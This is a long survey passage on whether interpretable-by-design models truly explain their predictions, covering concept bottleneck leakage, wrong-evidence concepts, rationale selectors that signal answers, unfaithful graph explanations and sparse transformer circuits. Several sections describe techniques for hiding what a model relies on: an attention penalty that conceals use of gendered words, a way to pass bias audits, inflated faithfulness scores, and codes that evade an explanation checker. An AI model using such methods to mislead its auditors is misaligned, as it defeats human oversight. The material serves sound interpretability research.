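Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments weakens the case that a model is transparent if it responds to corrections. It applied the same training step to an ordinary network and treated 22 of its internal units as concepts. These units were never trained to predict concepts, and nothing restricted what else reached the head. The network still learned to respond to corrections as a CBM does, and the units came to predict their concepts moderately well, with an average AUC of 80.79%. A model can therefore pass the correction test even when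 most of its information bypasses the units treated as concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaky model explains its predictions only in part, but replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's output. The 22 concepts cannot fully account for the species, but they can account for the output of a model whose head receives nothing else, including its many wrong outputs. Someone examining the 47.61% model can at least rule out that the head used anything beyond the 22 scores, although the encoder may have derived those scores from the wrong part of the picture.

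The 73.31% model is the better choice for someone who wants to identify birds and correct the occasional mistake. However, a spurious cue could reach the hybrid model's head through any of the 500 unnamed units, and finding it there would take the same post hoc analysis that an ordinary network requires. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but leaves it aside as a general problem of deep networks.

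## Correctly named concepts detected from the wrong evidence

A concept score can be correct, and carry no information beyond the concept's true value, yet still be based on the wrong part of the image. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on the CUB bird dataset gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one photograph. When the researchers removed the bird's head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere.

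Rounding the scores turns leakage into visible errors, but it does not reveal this fault, because "yes" is the correct answer. The fault shows only when the real evidence and the evidence that usually accompanies it do not occur together, as in a bird with a grey forehead and an unusual belly.

### Why accuracy on similar images does not help

Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, every bird with a yellow beak stands in front of water and no other bird does. A detector for yellow beaks and a detector for water then give the same output on every photograph, so testing on images from the same collection cannot distinguish them, however many are used.

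The association doesn't have to be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove that a detector can ignore a concept entirely, work only from other concepts, and still have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

Here s is the number of clues among the other concepts. Each clue appears in at least a share β of the images and is wrong about the target concept in at most a share α of the cases where it appears. The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the error rate is at most 0.02 + 0.028, or just under 5%. A "yellow beak" score computed from legs, wings and belly would therefore be right for more than 95% of the birds. The theorem shows only that such detectors exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces them.

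The usual CUB labels make it particularly easy for a network to predict concepts correctly from the wrong evidence. Koh and colleagues' majority vote gives all birds of a species the same 112 concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get every label right without detecting any of the concepts.

### Two cards that always appear together

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, avoided inaccurate labels by using artificial images of playing cards. Each image shows three cards, each card is a concept, and the model must name the hand in three-card poker. One version of the dataset draws the cards at random from the full pack. A second draws from all possible hands but makes each type of hand equally common. The third contains only six fixed hands, made from 11 cards, so every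 straight flush is the two, three and four of hearts.

Average concept accuracy was highest with the fixed hands, at 99.99%, compared with 99.93% with random cards and 99.91% with the balanced hands. Furby and colleagues traced each concept score back through the network to the pixels that had raised it. With random cards and balanced hands, 70% to 80% of this positive relevance was on the correct card for most concepts. The share was 30% to 40% for an ordinary network with the same architecture, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed hands, the share was low for most concepts.

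The two and the four of hearts occur only in the straight flush, so every training image contains both or neither. (Furby and colleagues also count the three of hearts among the inseparable cards, but their list of hands puts it in the straight as well.) Write x₂ = 1 if the two is visible and x₄ = 1 if the four is. A detector for the four might compute

score for "four of hearts" = w × x₄ + (1 − w) × x₂

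Because x₂ and x₄ are equal in every training image, this score matches the concept labels for any value of w, not just w = 1.

Suppose a test image contains the two of hearts but not the four. The score for the four is 1 − w, which is 0 if the detector relies on the four and 1 if it relies on the two. In the second case, the explanation lists a card that isn't there. The detector for the two could also rely on either card. If both detectors rely on the two, the model reports both cards. If both rely on the four, it reports neither. If each relies on the other's card, the model reports the four but not the two. These three models and the one whose detectors rely on the correct cards would have identical concept accuracy on the original test set.

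A user who noticed the false "four of hearts" could overwrite it with 0. But the head would receive a combination that never occurred in training, so the training data do not determine how it should respond. Furby and colleagues do not report a test with only one of the two cards, so it is unknown which of these errors their models would make.

Showing a card alongside different cards is not always enough either to make a network detect it from the right evidence. The four of diamonds appears in two hands that have no other card in common, yet it was not among the concepts that the network detected from the right part of the image. With only six hands, a network can infer the labels of all 11 cards by recognising the hand. Drawing cards at random prevents this, because a pack of 52 allows 22,100 combinations of three cards and the training set had 7,000 images.

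The difference barely showed in a measure of how much information the concepts carry about one another. On this measure, where 0 is ideal, the models for fixed hands scored 0.26, compared with 0.21 for random cards and 0.19 for balanced hands.

### Heat maps of concept detectors

The first evidence from real photographs came from heat maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) took CUB photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly and applied three methods that mark the pixels to which a concept score is most sensitive. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

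Margeloiu and colleagues got the same result whether they trained the encoder together with the head or on the concepts alone. Independent training removes the incentive for leakage, but it still rewards the use of any evidence that predicts the concept labels. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), by the group that ran the card experiment, reports that a CBM did not need to see a bird part to predict a concept about it, such as a bill shorter than the head.

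These findings rest on example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing heat map methods may be poorly suited to concept detectors. Huang and colleagues tried to measure the problem. For each concept in a photograph, they find the strongest point on its heat map, draw a box 90 pixels wide around it, and check whether the box contains the body part that the concept describes. The trustworthiness score is the percentage of cases where the box contains that part. They cropped the photographs to the bird, so the wrong evidence is mostly other parts of the bird, not the background.

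The table gives their results for two of the eight encoders they tested on CUB. The post hoc CBM turns a trained network into a CBM, and the label-free CBM takes its concepts from a language model and CLIP.

| Model | ResNet-34, trustworthiness | ResNet-34, species right | DeiT-Small, trustworthiness | DeiT-Small, species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 21.1 | 79.1 | 12.4 | 79.6 |
| Hard CBM | 25.2 | 80.4 | 12.9 | 80.6 |
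| Label-free CBM | 32.3 | 79.8 | 14.4 | 78.4 |
| Post hoc CBM | 36.9 | 80.5 | 10.7 | 79.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.5 | 81.1 | 46.3 | 81.5 |

The models differ by two or three percentage points in accuracy but by a factor of three or more in trustworthiness. The hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no concept predictions to its head, does little better than the original.

Huang and colleagues blame a step in the older models that averages the encoder's output over the whole image before predicting the concepts. Their model skips this step and predicts concepts from prototypes that each match one position. One of its extra training objectives pushes concepts about the same body part towards the same place and other concepts apart. This needs no location labels, but someone must group the concepts by body part.

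The comparison favours Huang and colleagues' new model because they located its evidence with its own prototypes, whose positions they had adjusted during training, but located the older models' evidence with Grad-CAM++, a post hoc heat map. A low score for an older model may therefore partly reflect an inaccurate heat map. A prototype's position also does not prove where its evidence came from, as the trigger in the corner of PIP-Net's images showed.

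### Covering the right part and the wrong part

A more direct check is to cover part of the image. If the "tail colour" score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change it and covering the head should not. Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant body parts, and concept accuracy fell much further in their full model than in a version trained without the extra objectives. This supports their claim without relying on a heat map, although the comparison does not include the older CBMs.

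Raman and colleagues tested several kinds of CBM by masking relevant and irrelevant regions of images. One set of images contained simple shapes, with a triangle or a square chosen independently for each position. The others were the CUB bird images and COCO, which shows everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows how much a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed on average when the mask covered the concept's own region or another concept's region. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a range of possible values to express uncertainty.

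| Model | Shapes, own | Shapes, other | Birds, own | Birds, other | Scenes, own | Scenes, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free CBM | – | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

On the birds, which part the mask covered made almost no difference. The small size of the changes is weak evidence on its own, because a bird lacks most of the 112 attributes and a score near zero has little room to fall. But Raman and colleagues also looked separately at tail colour and tail shape in cases where the model was at least 75% confident, and even large masks over the tail did not change those scores much.

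On the shapes, the original CBM responded as intended when a shape was covered. That shape's score moved by half the scale, and covering a different shape hardly changed it. But in another of their tests, Raman and colleagues searched for the change, of any size, to the pixels outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. The same model's scores shifted by 1.000 on average, the maximum possible. In the main experiment on shapes, every model shifted by at least 0.4, and deeper networks generally shifted more. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images did not bring the shift below about 0.6 without a loss of accuracy.

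The search shows that someone could manipulate a concept score from outside its region, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did with ProtoPNet. Masking is better evidence of what the model relies on in ordinary photographs. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs where possible, partly because these shifted less in the search (0.724 and 0.635). The masking results support this advice only in part, because on the shapes, where the correct region is always clear, covering the wrong region affected both models almost as much as covering the right one.

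The CBMs' own explanations revealed none of these faults. They were found with heat maps, masks and targeted noise, which are post hoc methods that work the same way on an ordinary network. The CBM did make the tests easier to set up and interpret. It has a score that is supposed to depend on the tail, so an investigator knows which region to cover and which number should change.

### Labels that narrow down the evidence

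The card experiment suggests labelling each image separately and including many combinations of concepts. Furby and colleagues looked for the same effect in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "fluid around the lung". They trained one model on the original labels, which differ from image to image, and others on subsets in which the same three, four or five concepts always appeared together. The models trained on these subsets produced heat maps that highlighted similar regions for every concept in an X-ray. With the original labels, the maps differed between concepts and often fell within the areas that radiologists had outlined.

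The improvement was modest. Even the best concepts drew less than 40% of their positive relevance from the outlined areas, and some, such as "lung opacity", scored higher with the fixed sets. Furby and colleagues attribute those higher scores to luck, because a model that uses one region for everything will score well on the concept that belongs there. The fixed sets were also much smaller (636 to 44,974 images), so variety was not the only difference.

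Raman and colleagues varied the number of concept combinations more systematically, training on between 25% and 100% of those in the data. They then compared images that had the same value for one concept but differed in others, and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. This difference shrank as the number of combinations grew, and with half of them it had already fallen to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and scenes. Removing combinations also removed training images, so the amount of data may explain part of the effect.

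Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, argue that the labels are also a reason for doubt, because a plain "yes" does not indicate which part of the image it refers to. They find that a model is more likely to be unable to tell two concepts apart when the concepts are strongly correlated. They also report promising first results from weighting errors differently during training, which would be cheaper than collecting new images.

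Removing every correlation would also prevent useful guesses, though. If a branch hides a bird's tail, guessing its colour from the body is sensible and often right. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that user corrections improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. A developer who only wants correct scores may welcome such guesses, but they would mislead a reader who takes "white tail" to mean that the model detected a white tail.

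### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Labelling images by hand is expensive, so many newer CBMs rely on CLIP or another vision-language model instead, either using its scores directly or training an encoder to reproduce them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such designs on three datasets, using experts' lists of concepts. The automatic labels could differ considerably from expert labels, and the models often predicted the right class from poor concepts. Concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with the other measures of concept quality, which covered leakage and mixing between concepts.

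Those measures do not test which part of the picture produced a score, but the label-free CBM in the two tables above belongs to this family. The evidence for its concepts was in the right place about a third of the time at best, and on the birds, masking the wrong part affected it as much as masking the right one. Furby and colleagues mention a label-free CBM that assigned the concept "long tail with white stripes" to a bird whose tail was not visible.

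Automatic labels should help because they can vary from image to image, but the labelling model may also rely on the wrong evidence. A CBM that learns to reproduce CLIP's scores for "yellow beak" also learns any background cue that influences those scores. Its concept accuracy would look excellent when measured against CLIP's labels. To find the cue, the owner would have to analyse CLIP.

The vision-language-guided CBM, one of the designs that Debole and colleagues tested, obtains a box around each concept as well as a label. It discards doubtful detections and can add the contents of the boxes to the training images, so that the concepts depend less on the background. People can verify this training data by looking at the boxes, but the finished model may still use other evidence when it processes a whole photograph.

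### Concepts tied to pictures

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* describes a model meant to show the evidence for each concept. A separate network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face. The encoder compares each part with a set of stored pictures, called prototypes, and assigns it the concepts listed beside the best match. A reader can inspect the full table of pictures and concepts. Each prototype is a real piece of a training image, and the model recomputes its internal representation from that picture, so the representation cannot hold information that the picture lacks. Because the model blanks out everything outside a part before processing it, the background cannot influence the score for "blond hair" if the cut is accurate.

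In a test with pairs of coloured digits, the designers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the threes in the training data as "1" and 30% of the fours as "8". Some rows of the table then showed a three beside the concept "1", an obvious error. A standard CBM has no such table to edit, but here deleting the wrong rows raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

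A spurious cue would be harder to find this way because it doesn't produce a mismatch. A picture of a yellow-beaked bird on the water looks right beside the words "yellow beak", even if the model is responding to the water. Cutting the image around the part would exclude the water, but the designers didn't do this for the CUB birds. They treated the whole photograph as one part and compared images using a network already trained to recognise the species and their concepts. The model was about as accurate as a standard CBM (63.4% against 63.6%), but its prototype for "yellow beak" is an entire bird. Even with good cuts, the encoder determines which pictures count as similar, which is the weakness seen in the car prototypes.

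Another proposal anchors each concept to the average of the encoder's internal numbers for a few labelled examples. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), this provably limits the ways a model can reach the right label through wrong concepts, if the concepts form separate clusters in the encoder's internal space. That condition is hard to meet for concepts that always occur together, although *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) calls it mild. If the two and four of hearts always appear together, for example, the same images serve as examples of both. The method is also guaranteed to do only as well as full concept labels would. Furby and colleagues' fixed hands had full and correct labels, and most of their concept detectors still relied on the wrong cards.

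## Models whose selected evidence does not explain the prediction

Some interpretable-by-design models base each prediction on a few parts of the input and show the user those parts. These parts might be five words of a hundred-word film review or a small group of atoms in a molecule. Such a model needs no list of concepts, and its weights need not be sparse. The highlighted parts may not contain the evidence for the prediction, though readers naturally assume they do. Researchers have deliberately trained models with this defect and found that it can also arise unintentionally.

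### Attention kept off forbidden words

An attention model turns each word into a list of numbers, multiplies each list by a weight, and predicts from the sum. The weights add up to 1, and users often take them to show which words mattered. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep these weights off certain forbidden words while still using the words. They added a penalty to the training objective:

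penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if half the attention falls on those words and 0.01 if only 1% does. The penalty does not discourage the model from using the words in other ways.

The models' main task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and Pruthi and colleagues increased the imbalance by cutting the numbers of female surgeons and male non-surgeons to a tenth. The forbidden words were gendered, such as "she" and "Mr". The second task was to identify a person's gender from a biography that the researchers had labelled by its pronouns alone. The third was to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers attached an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each review and forbade all the words of the review itself.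 The fourth was to predict admission to graduate school from recommendation letters without attending to the applicant's rank or percentile.

The table gives percentages for two kinds of model, with λ = 1. The BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions. BERT is a larger network with several sets of attention weights, and the table gives the highest total from any one set. With the penalty, attention on the forbidden words was below 0.1% in every row.

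| Task | Model | Accuracy, forbidden words removed | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention on forbidden words, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 |
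| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 |
| Admission | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 |
| Admission | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence. No model exceeded 72.8% accuracy without the pronouns, so a model with almost perfect accuracy must be using them. The occupation task gives weaker evidence because gendered words added only two or three percentage points to accuracy. In the admission task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell to about what it had been without the ranks. The penalty may have stopped that model from using the ranks, in which case its attention weights were not deceptive.

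Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. A BiLSTM passes information from each word to its neighbours before it applies attention. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained model, it still identified the gender in over 99% of the biographies. In the same test, the accuracy of a simpler model that applies attention directly to the words fell to about 50%. The simpler model had learned larger values for the pronouns, which offset their small attention weights. An attention weight of 0.01 on a value of 50 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 1.

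Three graduate students then looked at 50 occupation predictions from each of several BiLSTMs, with the words highlighted according to their attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated model scored 2.67, not much less than the ordinary model's 3.00. Three participants are very few, although they agreed almost perfectly. The result is also unsurprising, because the manipulated model's highlighting contained no sign of gender.

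### Was attention ever an explanation?

One can reply that attention was never a complete explanation. Developers introduced it to match words between languages in machine translation, and it improves accuracy even if no one looks at the weights. The weights apply to numbers that may already combine information from several words, and the size of those numbers also affects the prediction. On this view, Pruthi and colleagues refuted a claim that a careful user would not have made.

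Researchers were already debating whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to Pruthi and colleagues, Jain and others had found alternative attention weights that left a trained model's predictions unchanged, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Pruthi and colleagues object that nobody would rely on those weights because the model never produces them, whereas their own models do produce the misleading weights. They leave open whether an ordinarily trained model's attention is informative. Their occupation results suggest that it can be, since the ordinary BiLSTM placed half its attention on gendered words.

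The reply accurately describes how attention works, but people have used attention as if it were an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, used it to check occupation classifiers for gender bias. Someone who controlled the training could use the penalty to pass such a check.

The reply also does not cover models that pass only the selected parts to the network that makes the final prediction. The rest of the input cannot influence that network through neighbouring words, and the models' designers gave this restriction as the reason to trust the explanation. But another network has to process the whole input to select those parts.

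### A selector that signals the answer

A select-then-predict model consists of two networks trained together. The selector processes the whole text and picks a few words, and the predictor receives only those words. Training rewards correct labels and penalises long selections.

Suppose the model classifies three-word reviews and may select one word. It could select the word that expresses the opinion, or it could use "beer" as a signal for positive reviews and "tastes" as a signal for negative ones:

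| Review | Selecting the evidence | Signalling the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer tastes great | great | beer | positive |
| beer tastes awful | awful | tastes | negative |

Both methods are always right and use one word, so they score equally on the training objective. If the opinion were a phrase such as "not bad", selecting the evidence would take two words and signalling only one, so signalling would score better.

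When the model signals, the selector does all the classifying and the predictor only decodes the selector's choice. The predictor bases its answer on "tastes" alone, but the explanation omits that the selector had read "awful". A reader might conclude that the reviewer had complained about the taste in particular.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this degeneration and shows that it occurs without an attacker. In one beer review from its experiments, the reviewer complained that the drink looked like swamp water. A model whose selector also received a predicted label chose a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. The paper proposes adding a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and training rewards the selector when this network fails. In the three-word example, the third network could predict the label from "awful" if that word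 were left out, so the selector would have to select it. With the third network added, the model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same beer review.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem. *FR* (2022) deliberately skewed the selector of a standard select-then-predict model towards degeneration. Between the mildest skew and the strongest, the model's accuracy went from 87.2% to 87.6%, while its F1 score for agreement with the words that people had marked as evidence fell from 43.9 to 8.8. When the selector and the predictor shared an encoder, as *FR* proposes, the F1 score fell only from 59.6 to 51.0.

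Clean data do not prevent this problem either. In the three-word reviews, "beer" is equally common in both classes, but the selector picks it only from positive reviews, creating a spurious cue that the original data did not contain. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes degeneration to such spurious correlations and cites earlier work arguing that some proposed remedies are not guaranteed to prevent it.

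### Checking the selection with a separate model

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input determines the label with certainty and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution under the usual training objective is a signalling selector that never selects more than one part. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and there are ten digits, so one pixel is enough. When they trained L2X, an existing select-then-predict method, to select a single pixel, it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

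Jethani and colleagues test for signalling with a separate classifier, EVAL-X, which they train on randomly chosen parts of the input. Its training doesn't include the selector's choices, so it cannot learn the code. In the review example, "beer" would appear equally often with both labels, so EVAL-X could do no better than chance. The table compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor on digits with EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selected pixels. INVASE is another existing method, and they built BASE-X for comparison.

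| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector. Signalling is the only plausible explanation for L2X's accuracy, because nobody could identify a digit from one pixel. The low EVAL-X score alone would not establish this. EVAL-X trains on about half the pixels at a time and hardly ever on a single one, so it could in principle classify such unusual selections poorly.

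The result was similar for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X and BASE-X reached about 75% with their own predictors, but EVAL-X scored 54.0% and 51.7% on their selections, close to guessing. For 50 X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether their selections showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

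A model may select real evidence but omit the feature that determined which evidence it selected. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts their risk of dying. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be the best predictor. A selector could use the troponin level to choose an image and pass on only that image, so the explanation would omit troponin. On artificial data with a feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected the feature, while the other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

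EVAL-X does not reliably detect codes designed to defeat it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports two simple codes that achieve the best possible scores. A code can avoid detection if its signals are themselves plausible evidence. Suppose a long review contains both "great" and "awful", and the model decides by the reviewer's name. If the selector shows "great" for a positive answer and "awful" for a negative one, EVAL-X will agree with either answer, although neither word influenced the decision.

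Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on a common measure called comprehensiveness, which is the drop in a model's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words. They put a detector in front of the model to recognise texts with missing words and lower the confidence for them. On film reviews, this raised attention's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above attention's original score.

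### Graph networks that point to irrelevant nodes

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor, e, selects a small subgraph as its explanation and a classifier, g, predicts from that subgraph, so the output for a graph G is g(e(G)). *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several such designs can be optimal while their explanations are unrelated to how they reach the answer.

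Their example asks whether most of the red and blue nodes in a graph are blue. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so these two nodes carry no information about the answer. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green. The model is always right, and its one-node explanation also satisfies the terms in the training objective that favour small selections. Swapping the two signals would work equally well, so two models that are always right could give the same explanation for opposite answers.

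The theorem requires that every graph contain one such uninformative node for each class and that the extractor mark every node as clearly relevant or irrelevant. Azzolin and colleagues extend the argument to subgraphs that do not appear in every graph. The theorem shows that these solutions exist but does not show that training will reach them.

Azzolin and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation by adding a training term that rewards the extractor for selecting nodes they chose in advance. They attacked three designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, on the coloured nodes and on graphs made from digits, molecules and sentences. The chosen nodes included background pixels and punctuation marks. No model lost more than two percentage points of accuracy, and some improved. The explanations closely matched the chosen nodes in every case except SMGNN on sentences, where the F1 score was 59.2%.

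Azzolin and colleagues tested the standard measures of faithfulness on these models' explanations, which were known to be unfaithful. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each measure rejected, as a range across the three designs. An ideal measure would reject 100%.

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
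| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

A graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node shows why the older tests fail. The model answers "no", and the explanation is the green node. Deleting edges does not change the number of nodes of each colour, so the answer stays "no". Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the model treats a tie as "no", so the explanation passes both tests.

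The proposed test, EST (Extension Sufficiency Test), keeps the explanation and tries many different portions of the remaining graph:

EST(R, G) = the largest difference between the outputs for G and G′, over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

R is the explanation. One possible G′ contains the green, violet and blue nodes but no red ones. The model then answers "yes", which shows that the green node did not determine the answer.

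Trying every portion would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 per graph. With that limit, EST missed about half the bad explanations for the coloured nodes, and more trials raised the rejection rate only to about 65%. EST may also reject a faithful explanation if a partial graph changes the model's prediction only because the graph is unusual. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms so that fewer users are deceived.

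Finally, they trained the three designs without the manipulation. SMGNN learned to select green and violet nodes with 98.9% accuracy on the coloured graphs. On the digits it selected background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT mostly selected the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2.4%. DIR classified 82.5% of the sentences correctly while highlighting punctuation and words such as "the".

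Azzolin and colleagues did not train these models to hide anything, but they chose settings that encourage short explanations. For example, they set DIR to keep only 10% of each sentence instead of the usual 60%. Their results may not show how often the problem arises with standard settings, but developers who want readable explanations also have a reason to make them short.

Longer selections can fail to show which words mattered. On the sentences, GSAT selected every word, and EST rejected none of these explanations because they left nothing out.

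## Sparse language models whose small circuits may mislead

The graph networks that Azzolin and colleagues tested show the user a small part of the input, whereas sparse language models are meant to let an engineer examine a small part of the network. This part, called a circuit, carries out one behaviour, and the engineer can follow its computation from the text to the prediction.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse language models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (posted November 2025, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026). Some of the models' circuits are small enough to draw in full. But the researchers obtain a circuit by removing the rest of the model, and the part that remains may do the task differently from the whole model.

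### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or shorter pieces. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information between tokens, while the other layers consist of neurons that process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel.

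Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They lowered the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron connects to only a few channels.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search minimises

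task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where the constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The loss is −log(probability of the correct token). Gao and colleagues usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. A node outside the circuit stays in place, but the algorithm freezes its output at its average over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input.

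At the same task loss, a sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

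### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first layer contains two relevant neurons. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of opening mark. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to choose which earlier token to attend to and copies the classifier's value from that token.

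Suppose the classifier gives +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for all other tokens, and the head places 90% of its attention on the opening mark. The head then writes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the opening mark is double and 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 if it is single. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single mark more likely.

Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings in this way on their task. They are more cautious about other text, where some nodes respond to more than one thing. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9.

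The description also treats one part of the attention head, its query, as constant. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss across all the training text by about 18% as much as removing the query did. The approximation causes only a small error on this task, but the higher loss shows that the query does something elsewhere that the description omits.

### Tests of the circuits

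Gao and colleagues' circuits passed two tests, one for sufficiency and one for necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when every other node is frozen at its average value. It is necessary if the model fails when the circuit's own nodes are frozen and the rest are left intact.

Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict mistakes, which is more persuasive because the prediction concerned the whole model. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens, so two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 100 give 0.02. They inferred that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and the unpruned model did. It also made the opposite mistake when they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.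 Dense models of similar ability also mistook long nested lists for simple ones.

Gao and colleagues concede that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts, since an irrelevant node could take any of its usual values without harming performance. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass. But they argue that using averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because the unnatural internal state this creates should usually harm performance.

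### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

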